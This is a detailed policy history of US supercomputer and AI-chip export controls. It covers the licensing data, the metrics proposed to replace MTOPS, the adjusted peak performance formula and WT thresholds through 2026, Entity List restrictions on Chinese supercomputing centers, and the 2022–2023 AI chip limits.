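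The 1994 paper is the closest thing to testimony from inside a controlled program. One of its Russian co-authors, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the nuclear weapons laboratory that later bought the IBM computers. The paper reports that Soviet users worked hard on mathematical models, algorithms and system software to make up for their slow machines. The Russian authors thought this had been very successful for high-priority work. Sofronov was in a position to know, but he and his colleagues were also judging their own profession's work, and the paper attributes the opinion to the Russian side alone. It gives no example of a calculation finished on time or late.

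Even if they were right, the controls hurt the Soviet Union, because skilled mathematicians spent their time compensating for bad hardware. Besides extra time and expense, Goodman and colleagues list burdens such as losing the manufacturer's training and support, risking detection, and having to settle for a less suitable technology. India's experience fits the last of these. But a handicap in computing does not necessarily delay weapons by the same amount. Russia was years behind in computers but had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, which it had developed with the help of extensive testing. In other programs, the obstacle might be manufacturing. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a country that uses a supercomputer to design an advanced fighter but cannot build it.

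Supporters of strict controls sometimes cited the opposite kind of evidence. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention a claim, made during a Senate debate in 2001, that China had recently used supercomputers to improve its nuclear weapons. If true, this suggests that the machines were useful and that China had obtained or built some. But we can't tell from it whether the controls had delayed China by one year, ten years or not at all. The lack of an estimate doesn't prove that the controls failed, because governments have no reason to publish delays in their secret weapons programs.

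### Licenses and lost sales

The number of licenses issued is the most precise measure of the burden on American companies. It fell by 89 percent in two years, and GAO's figures for applications show what else changed:

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Denied | Withdrawn without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 459 | 395 | 1 | 63 |
| 1997 | 125 | 42 | 6 | 77 |

The share of applications that the Commerce Department approved dropped from 86 percent to 34 percent, most likely because the 1996 rule had removed most routine sales from the licensing system and left the doubtful ones. The department denied few applications outright in either year, but the number of denials understates the effect of the controls, because some companies withdrew applications and others presumably never applied.

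As licensing declined, recorded exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in 1997, and those to Tier 3 countries rose from 25 to 171. The exact rate of growth is uncertain because the 1995 figures cover machines above 1,500 MTOPS that received licenses, while the 1997 figures cover machines of at least 2,000 MTOPS that companies reported exporting. Some of the growth also came from faster chips, which raised ordinary models above the threshold.

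Manufacturers had long said that the controls cost them business. Johnston describes their frustration in the late 1980s, when European and Japanese competitors began to win markets closed to American firms. In June 1993 a Sun Microsystems executive complained that American workstations and personal computers were losing market share to Taiwanese and Korean companies outside the CoCom system. The Clinton administration said that its reforms that autumn would let American manufacturers compete freely in a market worth $35 billion, but that figure was the size of the market, not an estimate of the sales the controls had prevented.

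GAO found much less damage in 1998. American exporters reported losing no sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign competitors, and managers of their overseas subsidiaries did not claim that delivery delays caused by export rules had led to any lost sales. The companies said they competed mainly with one another. Both accounts can be true because the earlier complaints concerned cheaper computers and much lower thresholds.

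GAO's finding also has two gaps. Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray and was one of the most important manufacturers, refused to meet the auditors while it was under criminal investigation. And the finding covers only sales lost to foreign competitors. It would leave out any case where a Chinese institute could not get an American machine and bought nothing, or connected some PCs instead.

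By the end of the MTOPS era, the trade most affected by the controls was small. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that license applications to send computer equipment, technology and software to China were worth $35 million in fiscal 2004. The United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China in calendar 2004, so most of this trade evidently needed no license. Those exports made up about 3 percent of US exports of such goods worldwide and roughly 0.1 percent of all US exports.

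These numbers are relevant to industry's broader argument that the controls could harm national security. The American military increasingly bought commercial technology, and companies funded the next generation of products with income from the current one. If American firms lost sales to foreign competitors because of the controls, those competitors could spend more on research and eventually overtake them. Opponents of this argument, such as Senator Jon Kyl, replied that the United States should not arm countries that threatened it, whatever the commercial benefit.

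The industry's argument depends on how large the lost sales were, and trade figures include only the sales that took place. If the controls had cut American computer exports to China in half, the lost sales in 2004 would have been $780 million, equal to about 3 percent of actual American computer exports worldwide. A loss of that size would have mattered to some manufacturers, but it would hardly have decided who led the industry. The exporters had a stronger case about the future, because they expected the Chinese market to grow, and a single year's sales could not test that expectation.

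## What was proposed in place of MTOPS, and why was another number chosen?

By 2000 most experts agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure and that clusters had defeated a limit on single machines, but they did not agree on a replacement. In December 2000 GAO listed 12 ideas it had collected from officials, computer companies and the national weapons laboratories. The Commerce Department's technical advisory committee had studied three of them (counting processors, measuring power and using a benchmark), and nobody had fully assessed any of the 12. Two would have tied the threshold to an index. These are the other ten:

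| Idea | How it would work | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Require a license for computers with, say, eight or more processors | No more accurate than MTOPS; experts disagree about what a processor is; very fast or unusual chips need exceptions |
| Measure power | Relate a computer's watts per MTOPS to the size of its case | Equally fast computers get different ratings if their cases differ |
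| Run a benchmark | Rate a computer by its result on a standard test, such as Linpack | The result changes with the operating system; companies may never agree on a test, and can design machines around it |
| Rate at largest possible size | Assume that every processor slot is full | Buyers can still link computers or insert faster chips later |
| Match clusters | Raise the threshold to the 50,000–70,000 MTOPS that clusters reach, and keep revising it | No consistent way to choose the level |
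| Control software | Restrict the programs that do military work | Owners already protect the sensitive programs, and the rest spread too easily |
| Control connections | Restrict the switches and cards that link computers | Factories around the world make them cheaply |
| Measure memory bandwidth | Rate a computer by how fast data moves between its processors and main memory | None listed; the Defense Department was still studying it |
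| Monitor remotely | Attach a device that reports to the United States | Buyers must cooperate and could tamper with it; it cannot show what the computer is being used for |
| Prepare countermeasures | Plan for what other countries' forces will do with the computers | None listed |

Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations. The advisory committee called it an accepted industry standard and thought it might become more useful for machines of around 100,000 MTOPS. But an exporter could not be sure of the result without knowing which operating system the customer would use.

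Most of the proposals did not address clusters. Controls on connections would have done so directly, but only if all the equipment came from the United States or from countries bound to enforce American rules.

The bandwidth proposal was based on the view that clusters could not be controlled. It would have applied only to traditional supercomputers, such as those from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which could solve military problems that programmers could not divide among many machines. Industry experts estimated the market for them at about 300 a year, few enough for manufacturers to track.

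Planning countermeasures would have made sense whether or not the controls worked. GAO suggested that Congress require the Defense Department to plan them, but later closed the suggestion with the note "No action taken."

### A threshold that would update itself

Officials kept having to raise the MTOPS limit because it was set at a fixed level of performance while computers kept improving. Indexing the limit would have raised it automatically. Counting processors was a simple way to do this, because a limit of eight processors allows faster computers whenever chips improve, without any change to the regulations.

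Sandia National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, worked out a version based on sales. Every six months, or when a company petitioned, the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide which American microprocessors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The license level would then be a fixed multiple of one such chip's performance. A manufacturer would also have to prove that its computer was an ordinary commercial product by first selling perhaps 100 or 500 units in the United States, and possibly in Tier 1 countries.

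If the limit had been eight times the performance of a mass-produced chip, a 3,250 MTOPS chip would have set it at 26,000, close to the 28,000 that officials chose in August 2000. The limit would have risen to 48,800 when the 6,100 MTOPS chip reached mass production. Officials would not have needed to forecast anything, and manufacturers could have sold eight-processor computers with the new chip to China without a license.

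The index could also have produced a stricter limit than the one officials chose. Eight times the Itanium's 6,500 MTOPS is 52,000, far below the 190,000 that officials adopted in 2002. They based that limit on a 32-processor server that was not yet selling and so would have failed Sandia's sales test.

Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and some in the industry doubted that the government could keep up with the market even on this schedule. A government official objected that the index had no basis in national security. A chip is just as useful to a weapons designer after a company has sold a million of them. The criticism was fair, but it applied equally to the existing practice, because officials had been using market forecasts to set limits since 1999.

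Other experts suggested using the Top500 list, which ranks computers by their Linpack results. Exporters might need a license for any machine fast enough to rank 500th, 250th or 100th. The universities of Tennessee and Mannheim had updated the list twice a year since 1993, and anyone could check the test. Supporters pointed out that one or two new chips could not suddenly move the threshold, as they could under MTOPS.

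There were objections to this proposal, though GAO reports none. The list's compilers relied partly on a questionnaire, so the list could omit secret machines. A new model would have no rank until someone had run Linpack on it, which would bring back the problem of the operating system. Rank is also relative, so a limit at rank 500 would always have covered the fastest few hundred designs and released each one once it fell below that rank, even if it was still valuable to a weapons program.

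Either index would have reduced the delay in updating the limit, but someone would still have had to choose the multiple or the rank. Automatic increases would also have conflicted with the 1997 act, which required the President to justify each new level to Congress and then wait.

### The case for ending hardware controls

Some advisers wanted no threshold at all for most countries. In December 1999 a Defense Science Board task force finished a study of how the United States could keep its military lead in a global economy. CCRE's *What Experts Are Saying About Export Controls & National Security*, a page from the industry coalition that later asked for the 190,000 MTOPS limit, quotes the study at length. The task force wanted to protect only essential military technologies that the United States alone possessed. Microprocessors did not qualify, since Intel had more than 50,000 authorized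 dealers. The task force also supported the industry's argument that lost exports would mean less research, noting that computer and satellite companies earned 50 to 60 percent of their revenue abroad.

The Defense Department spent the following year looking for another way to control hardware. In January 2001, Secretary of Defense William Cohen wrote to Congress that no alternative to MTOPS was feasible. He argued that ineffective controls could do harm by giving a false sense of protection and occupying staff who could enforce better ones.

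President Clinton accepted this conclusion when he called that month for the repeal of the 1997 act's computer provisions. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), a fact sheet dated January 10, names clusters as the most important obstacle to controlling hardware. The act still required a limit in MTOPS, so Clinton raised it to 85,000 and left the larger decision to his successor.

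His chief of staff explained the figure to reporters that day. According to the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), the Defense Department had determined that relatively unskilled people could easily network uncontrolled computers to reach 85,000 MTOPS. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department compared this to 32 Pentium III chips. GAO staff later testified that the department had projected what Tier 3 countries could achieve with clusters by the end of 2001. The administration had therefore matched the threshold to clusters, one of the ideas on GAO's list, while asking Congress to end the need for a threshold.

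One proposal was to concentrate on controlling software instead of hardware. Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) describes a Defense Department report of February 2 that recommended this, noting that controls meant for high-end supercomputers now restricted low-end and midrange servers. At a briefing, a reporter asked why software would be easier to control than hardware, when data could cross borders more easily than crates of computers. Deputy Secretary of Defense Rudy DeLeon replied that he meant highly specialized military programs, which took a long time to write and depended on data, most of it classified, for checking their results.

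There was good reason to guard such programs, because a weapons code contains some of the test results and experience that, according to the Energy Department, limited other countries more than hardware did. But Reinsch said the software was already classified and controlled, and Podesta said the administration was not expanding the definition. The proposal mainly added money for technical protection. Defense officials had told GAO about programs that would run on only one type of machine or destroy themselves if tampered with, but the department was just beginning to examine the idea. The United States would have given up one control largely in return for better enforcement of another it already had.

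In June 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a report by a commission of 28 people from industry, government and universities. The commission recommended ending all export controls on computer hardware, protecting classified and military software, and helping the armed forces adopt commercial technology faster (Washington Technology, *Study*). It argued that powerful computers were not essential to building weapons. It also said the controls came from a time when the aim was to deny technology to the Soviet Union (quoted in Block 2001, *CSIS*).

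John Hamre, the president of CSIS, had been deputy secretary of defense. Senator Robert Bennett recalled Hamre testifying that he had firmly opposed these exports while in office. Hamre changed his mind when he realized that foreign companies with access to more markets might overtake American ones, and that the Pentagon might then have to buy from them.

### The case against

Senators Fred Thompson and John Warner disagreed in a letter that CSIS published with the report. They supported adopting new technology faster, which advocates called "running faster," but thought that ending hardware controls would give other countries "the means to catch up." A country that is able to withhold equipment from a rival can do so while also improving its own forces.

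Thompson had made a broader argument in March, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). He said Congress was "flying blind" because nobody independent had assessed how the looser limits would affect security. He asked why, if hardware really couldn't be controlled, it shouldn't be sold to Syria and Libya as well. He accepted that everyone might eventually obtain the technology, but thought slowing its spread was worthwhile.

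His question exposed a gap in the administration's case. Reinsch had said that once the Defense Department considered hardware controls futile, the controls had no security rationale except for embargoed states. But a buyer in Syria could also assemble a cluster from parts bought through dealers, so the embargo needed a purpose other than keeping computing power out, such as penalizing those states or expressing disapproval. Similar reasons might have applied to a weapons laboratory in China.

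Susan Westin of GAO testified that MTOPS was outdated but that this did not mean the government should have no measure or no controls. GAO criticized the justification for the 85,000 MTOPS level without saying that the level was wrong. It also objected that officials proposed to rely on software controls that did not yet exist.

Westin also had figures on what the government would lose by raising the notification level to match the license level. Exporters had filed more than 3,700 notices between February 1998 and September 2000. The agencies required license applications for 204 of these sales and did not approve 165 of them, or about 4 percent of the notices. She could not say how much those 165 sales would have mattered, because nobody had analyzed what the buyers could have done with the machines.

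Bennett replied with the example of Juno, an internet provider. Six weeks earlier, Juno had announced a plan to run calculations on its free subscribers' computers while their screen savers were on, and said that together the computers might be the world's fastest supercomputer. Bennett suggested that a hostile government might use such a network without importing any machines. Juno's plan suited only problems that programmers could divide into independent pieces, so there was still a case for controlling tightly connected machines. But the plan supported Bennett's request that any expert study continue indefinitely, since he expected conclusions reached in July to be obsolete by October.

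### Adjusted peak performance

Congress considered several bills to lift the controls, but the computer provisions of the 1997 act stayed in force. Reinsch read them as requiring a performance limit for Tier 3, so the government still needed a number. In 2004, the Defense and Energy departments looked for a better one by studying the government's computing needs and running benchmark tests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they identified a class of high-end proprietary computers that the government could still control, a formula for picking them out and a new level.

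In 2001 the Defense Department had concluded that no such alternative was feasible, because officials wanted to limit the computing power a country could acquire and clusters made that impossible. The 2004 review succeeded because it had a narrower aim. The new formula was meant to separate specialized supercomputers, above all vector machines, from computers built with ordinary chips, and it left most clusters out.

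The bureau had considered counting processors, but this raised problems of definition. It had also considered formulas that included memory or connection bandwidth, but these required even more confidential design data than CTP did. Adjusted peak performance (APP) avoids both problems by using a processor's type as a rough proxy for its performance on real problems.

To calculate it, an exporter finds how many additions and multiplications of 64-bit or longer numbers each processor can complete per clock cycle, and multiplies this by the clock speed to get its rate, R. The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight, W, and adds the results:

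APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weighting factor W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. Operations on shorter numbers no longer count, so multimedia instructions cannot inflate a cheap chip's rating. The formula also no longer discounts additional processors.

Consider two invented machines with the same peak speed. In each, all the processors share memory, and half the operations are additions and half multiplications. The last row gives the rating under the old formula, counting only the 64-bit floating-point units:

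| | Vector machine | Commodity machine |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 64 | 128 |
| Clock speed | 800 megahertz | 3,200 megahertz |
| 64-bit operations per cycle, per processor | 16 | 2 |
| Peak speed of the whole machine | 0.819 trillion operations per second | 0.819 trillion operations per second |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| APP | 0.737 WT | 0.246 WT |
| CTP | 616,000 MTOPS | 615,200 MTOPS |

CTP gives the two machines almost the same rating, while APP rates the vector machine three times as high as the commodity one. The bureau calls the weight of 0.3 a rough approximation of the relative performance it observed over a representative range of applications. A program that kept the commodity processors busy would run much better than the machine's rating suggests, and one that constantly waited for memory might run worse.

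Using two fixed weights also creates a sharp boundary between vector and non-vector processors. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs instructions that work on whole rows of 64-bit numbers, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers (fast storage inside the processor) of at least 64 numbers each. If a designer gave the chip seven vector registers instead of eight, the vector machine's rating would fall from 0.737 to 0.246 WT, although its performance might hardly change.

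### The level of 0.75 WT

In April 2005, the United States proposed a level of 0.75 WT to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. They agreed in December, and the American rule took effect on April 24, 2006. The bureau says officials considered which computers the Defense and Energy departments bought and used, which machines the government could control, what Tier 3 countries could achieve with various designs, and fairness between comparable products.

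The bureau cited Chinese clusters on the Top500 list as evidence of computing power already available abroad. It did not adopt some experts' proposal to index the threshold to the list automatically, so the new level would stay at 0.75 WT until officials changed it, however quickly the machines on the list improved.

Oddly, the clusters' performance helped determine the limit for other machines under the new system, but their own combined speed still did not count, as under CTP.

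The change of unit made it hard to see how far the limit had risen. If memory is shared and only 64-bit floating-point units are counted, 0.75 WT corresponds to about 625,000 MTOPS for a vector machine and 1,875,000 for a commodity machine, roughly three and ten times the old limit of 190,000. Both machines in the table would have needed a license for China under the old limit, but neither exceeded the new one. The vector machine would have exceeded it with two more processors, and the commodity machine with a total of 391 processors.

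The bureau acknowledged that it was loosening the controls. It expected license applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 percent, or six applications, over the next six months. The dispute over the formula therefore affected very few licenses, though the old limit may have discouraged companies from applying.

Officials also had to convert the lower limits that applied to embargoed countries. For each limit, they looked for a chip whose CTP equaled it, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. The limit of 6 MTOPS became 0.00001 WT, based on Intel's 386 chip of the 1980s. In one provision 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT, but in another 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT. There was no single conversion factor because chips could rank very differently under the two measures.

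### What the rule removed and what the act preserved

The 2006 rule abolished the regulations' separate section on high-performance computers and the special category of control that went with it. The bureau said they duplicated other requirements and burdened the public. The rule removed a missile-related control on ordinary digital computers that had no counterpart in the international missile agreement. It also dropped the published list of 36 safeguards, but anyone applying to send a high-performance computer to Tier 3 or an embargoed country still had to submit a security plan signed by the user.

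The 1997 act still governed changes to the limit. President George W. Bush reported the new level to Congress on February 3, 2006, more than the required 60 days before it took effect. The same rule moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1, but that change could not take effect until June 3, 120 days after the report.

The act's requirements for inspections and records also remained in force. A company that sent a computer above 0.75 WT to a Tier 3 country had to report the buyer, the serial number and the APP by the end of the following month. For sales to China, it also had to give the number of the Chinese end-user certificate.

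The bureau moved the CTP formula to the regulations' chapter on electronics, where it still determined some controls on microprocessors and the technology for making them. Officials also continued to use industry forecasts to set some limits. They set the limit for software and technology used to develop or produce computers at 0.04 WT, based on the chips that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007. The bureau warned that some of the reduction in license applications for complete computers might not last, because manufacturers would go on to sell faster ones.

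## What became of the supercomputer controls after 2006?

The supercomputer controls continued after the United States stopped using MTOPS in 2006. It still restricts sales of fast computers to China and the rest of Tier 3, and it still defines "fast" by a numerical threshold. That threshold is now measured in weighted teraflops (WT), and it rose from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 70 WT in 2023.

### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

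Since 2006, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed on each new level at their December meetings, and the United States has then changed its own rules. In 2002, by contrast, the United States acted first and asked the others to follow. The table shows five of the changes and omits the levels of 3.0 and 8.0 WT that applied between the second and third.

| Wassenaar decision | US change | Approximate delay | New level (WT) |
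|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | April 24, 2006 | 4 months | 0.75 |
| December 2009 | June 24, 2011 | 18 months | 1.5 |
| December 2015 | September 20, 2016 | 9 months | 12.5 |
| December 2017 | October 24, 2018 | 10 months | 29 |
| December 2021 | March 14, 2023 | 15 months | 70 |

The 1997 act explains only part of these delays. It still requires the government to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for Tier 3, and the government still does so. But according to the Federal Register (2011), Congress received the report on the 2009 decision on February 7, 2011, about 14 months after the meeting. The step from report to new level was faster in 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) raised the level less than four months after the President's June 1 report.

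The Secretary of Commerce now submits the reports on the President's behalf. The report on the 70 WT level went to Congress on January 13, 2023. Most of the rule that contained the new level took effect on February 24, but the level could not take effect until March 14, 60 days after the report.

The reasons for the increase resembled those of 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that servers with 32 processors were approaching 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the latest chips. Banks, hospitals, genetic researchers and fraud investigators increasingly wanted such machines for their databases. The Wassenaar members chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth.

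The last MTOPS limit was also based on a 32-processor server, although hardly anyone was selling one at the time. The reference machine therefore had the same number of processors in 2023 as in 2002. At 29 WT, each of the 32 processors could perform about 3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and at 70 WT about 7.3 trillion. Officials were no longer counting larger and larger machines as ordinary products, which helps explain why the level has doubled only about every 31 months since 2006, compared with about once a year under MTOPS.

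The bureau expected the 2023 increase not to change the number of license applications, because the new level was only keeping pace with technology. In its published explanation for 70 WT, the bureau discussed servers and their customers, but not what a military could do with a computer between 29 and 70 WT.

### The rules in 2026

The level appears to have remained at 70 WT in late 2026. The European Union updated its control list in 2025 to match the Wassenaar list of December 2024 and other lists. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows new entries for quantum computers and for computers containing certain chips, but no change to the computer level. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced further updates that December. If these included a higher level for computers, the United States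 could easily have needed more than a year to adopt it.

For most destinations, a computer's speed does not trigger a license requirement below 70 WT. Above 70 WT, the rules still depend on the destination's computer tier. Under the license exception for computers published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies can send a machine of any speed to Tier 1, which now includes most of the world, but the exception does not cover computers above 70 WT going to Tier 3. Tier 3 now includes China, Russia, India and Israel, as well as Iraq, Libya and Sudan, which were in Tier 4 in 1996.

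The exception also limits the sharing of technology with foreign nationals, which US law treats as an export even if the person works in the United States. An employer can show a Tier 3 national how to design or manufacture computers of up to 50 WT, and how to use computers of up to 140 WT. Before 2023 these limits were 16 and 32 WT. The bureau says that industry groups recommended the new figures in consultation with its staff.

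### Which computers are above the level?

In 2006, the threshold of 0.75 WT was close to the bottom of the Top500 list. For a computer with ordinary processors, which have a weight of 0.3, it equaled a peak speed of 2.5 trillion operations per second. The slowest machine on the list that June achieved about 2 trillion on Linpack.

In 2026, the slowest machine on the TOP500 list reached 2.66 petaflops, or 2,660 trillion operations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That was about 1,300 times the 2006 figure, while the threshold had risen 93-fold. At 70 WT, the limit for a computer with ordinary processors is 233 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of the speed needed to make the list. The real gap is somewhat larger, because the list uses Linpack results, which are lower than the peak speeds used for the threshold.

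Most of this gap had opened by 2019, when the slowest listed machine ran at more than ten times the threshold. Both figures have since grown by a factor of about two and a half. The threshold has risen with the speed of large commercial servers. Until recently, the speed of the listed machines grew much faster than that of those servers, partly because the listed machines used more and more processors.

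All 500 machines are therefore above the level if each counts as a single computer. That depends on the network, because the 2006 method adds up processors connected by a manufacturer's own specialized network but not those in an ordinary cluster. Eight of the ten fastest machines of June 2026 use such a specialized network. The other two, JUPITER in Germany and Microsoft's Eagle, use InfiniBand, a commercial product that many manufacturers install.

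If officials rated these two machines by their individual servers, Eagle would exceed the limit and JUPITER would not, even though JUPITER has the higher total peak. Eagle has 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips, eight to a server, and a total peak of about 847 petaflops. Each server therefore has a peak of about 470 trillion operations per second and a rating of about 141 WT, twice the limit. JUPITER has a total peak of 1,226 petaflops, but each server contains only four of the machine's main chips and would be rated at about 63 WT.

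Eagle's servers are so fast because they use accelerators, chips that work alongside a computer's main processors and perform many operations at once. More than half of the machines on the June 2026 list use them. Separate US rules have restricted exports of many such chips since 2022. Clusters of ordinary servers can still avoid the computer threshold.

### Restrictions on Chinese supercomputing centers

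Chinese machines have led the Top500 list in four periods since 2010:

| Machine | Lists it led | Linpack speed (petaflops) | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.6 | Intel Xeon, with Nvidia accelerators |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 to November 2015 | 33.9 | Intel Xeon, with Intel Xeon Phi accelerators |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 to November 2017 | 93.0 | Chinese SW26010 |
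| LineShine | June 2026 onward | 2,198 | Chinese LX2 |

The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which had built Galaxy-I in 1983, developed both Tianhe machines. The limit on complete computers did not stop it, because it obtained American chips and assembled the machines in China.

In February 2015, the Commerce Department added the university and the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The department said the Tianhe machines were believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. The restriction covered everything subject to US export rules, regardless of computing speed, so even an office laptop needed a license.

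The department had used this list since the 1990s, and the Indian computer facility that advertised clusters in 2000 was on it. But in 2015 the department targeted the owners and builder of the world's fastest computer, for whom 70 WT or any other threshold no longer mattered much.

The clearest effect was on Tianhe-2. Its builders had planned to upgrade it with newer Xeon Phi chips but had to replace its Intel accelerators with a Chinese design, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine did not appear on the TOP500 list until June 2018, at 61 petaflops. By then Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors, had been faster than that for two years.

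The restrictions may have added to China's effort to make its own processors, but they can't have started it. An earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight ranked first only 16 months after the 2015 decision, too soon for anyone to have designed a new processor and built such a machine in response.

In June 2019 the department added the manufacturer Sugon and several related firms to its list. Sugon's machines used chips based on designs from the American company AMD. In April 2021 the department added seven more organizations, including the chip designer Phytium and the supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

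Naming buyers addresses a weakness of the old thresholds, because a listed center needs a license even for a single processor, not just for a finished supercomputer. But it works only if sellers know where their goods are going. A center can try to buy through an unlisted company, as the Russian laboratory Arzamas-16 did when it bought IBM computers through a reseller in 1996.

### A license requirement for supercomputer use

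In October 2022, the United States also began to restrict goods intended for supercomputers, even if the buyer was not on any list. Exporters needed a license to supply many chips and computers, including some otherwise free of controls, if they knew the goods were for a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a combined peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 equipment racks. The government added Macau in January 2023, and a revision that October extended the requirement to other places under US arms embargoes (Federal Register, 2023).

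This is still a numerical compute trigger, but it applies to the whole installation, so a cluster of a thousand small servers counts the same as one large machine. That closes the gap that had made the MTOPS limits ineffective. The threshold of 100 petaflops is also more than 400 times the peak speed that the 70 WT level allows for ordinary processors. At least 21 machines on the June 2026 list exceeded 100 petaflops on Linpack, but the 100th-ranked machine reached only about 22 petaflops.

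The limit on volume keeps the definition from covering computers scattered across a city, but a builder could also stay outside the definition by spreading the same equipment over a larger space. A supplier of ordinary components may not know how large the finished system will be.

### LineShine

In June 2026 the Shenzhen center, which had been on the Entity List for more than five years, took first place on the TOP500 list with LineShine. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a machine with 13.8 million processor cores, a custom Chinese processor and its own network. It was the first on the list to exceed two exaflops (2,000 petaflops) without accelerators, and the first Chinese machine to rank first since 2017. Tom's Hardware emphasizes that China built it under sanctions and without Western accelerators. LineShine was still first in November, when the ten fastest machines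 were the same as in June, according to TOP500 (2026).

LineShine is strong evidence that the restrictions did not prevent a listed center from obtaining one of the world's most powerful computers, but much weaker evidence about whether they delayed it. The TOP500 list depends on owners submitting their machines, and Chinese organizations have largely stopped doing so. The number of Chinese machines on it fell from 228 in November 2019 to 18 in November 2026, and reports since 2021 have described Chinese exascale computers that never appeared there. The gap between 2017 and 2026 therefore doesn't show that China was behind for nine years.

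A processor designed in China may also depend on foreign manufacturing equipment or design software, and the published specifications do not show whether LineShine's does. They do show that LineShine is only modestly less efficient than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. LineShine performs 52 billion operations per second for each watt of power, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan.

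El Capitan, the American machine, has a higher theoretical peak than LineShine, at 2,821 petaflops to 2,736. LineShine came first because it achieved 80 percent of its peak on Linpack, while El Capitan achieved 64 percent. An export rating based on peak speed that weighted both machines equally would put El Capitan ahead.

The order also changes on a test that allows low-precision arithmetic, which is common in AI work. El Capitan leads that test with 16.7 exaflops, and LineShine is fourth with 7.9. TOP500 attributes LineShine's smaller gain to its lack of accelerators for such arithmetic.

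## Did the AI chip thresholds of 2022 repeat the pattern?

The thresholds for complete computers count only 64-bit arithmetic, but developers mostly train and run AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore set separate limits for the chips that do this work. Chipmakers soon designed products to fit just under those limits, and officials have revised the rules several times since. The chip limits have moved in both directions, unlike the MTOPS limits, which only rose.

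### Two tests for a chip

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages that October. The rule required companies to get a license before sending China any chip that met two tests, or any computer containing such a chip, and officials would normally deny the application.

The 2022 control applied to chips that met two thresholds. The number of operations a chip could perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, had to be at least 4,800. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than ordinary working memory. A separate control on goods for Chinese supercomputers covered many chips below these thresholds.

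The communication test made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A fast chip with slow connections is less useful for this training, much as a cluster on an office network was less useful for weather forecasting.

Gupta and Reddie note in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (2023) that the limits matched Nvidia's A100 almost exactly. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16, or 4,992, and it exchanges 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. It made the same change to the newer H100 to create the H800. A chip needed a license only if it met both tests, so slowing the connections was enough to avoid the requirement.

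Gupta and Reddie also say that the Cerebras WSE-2 fell below the limits without a redesign. It has hundreds of thousands of cores on a single piece of silicon, so it can do some AI work with little help from other chips. They mistakenly describe the two tests as alternatives. The controls covered only chips that met both, so a chip of this kind could far exceed the processing level and still be free to export.

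### Performance and density

On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the communication test. It had concluded that the chips made for China could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability," according to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two new measures took its place:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

PD = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

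Total processing performance (TPP) is nearly the same as the old processing measure. The exporter calculates it for each bit length the chip can handle and uses the highest result. Performance density (PD) counts only the area of silicon that does the calculating and is made with a relatively modern process. This area includes the silicon's built-in memory but not separate memory stacks.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It performs half as many operations with 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Its area is 814 square millimeters, so its PD is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

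| Type of chip | Full license | Lighter procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Designed or marketed for data centers | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with PD of 5.92 or more | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with PD of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with PD of 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Other, such as gaming chips | Not required | TPP of 4,800 or more |

Under the lighter procedure, an exporter had to apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping a chip to China.

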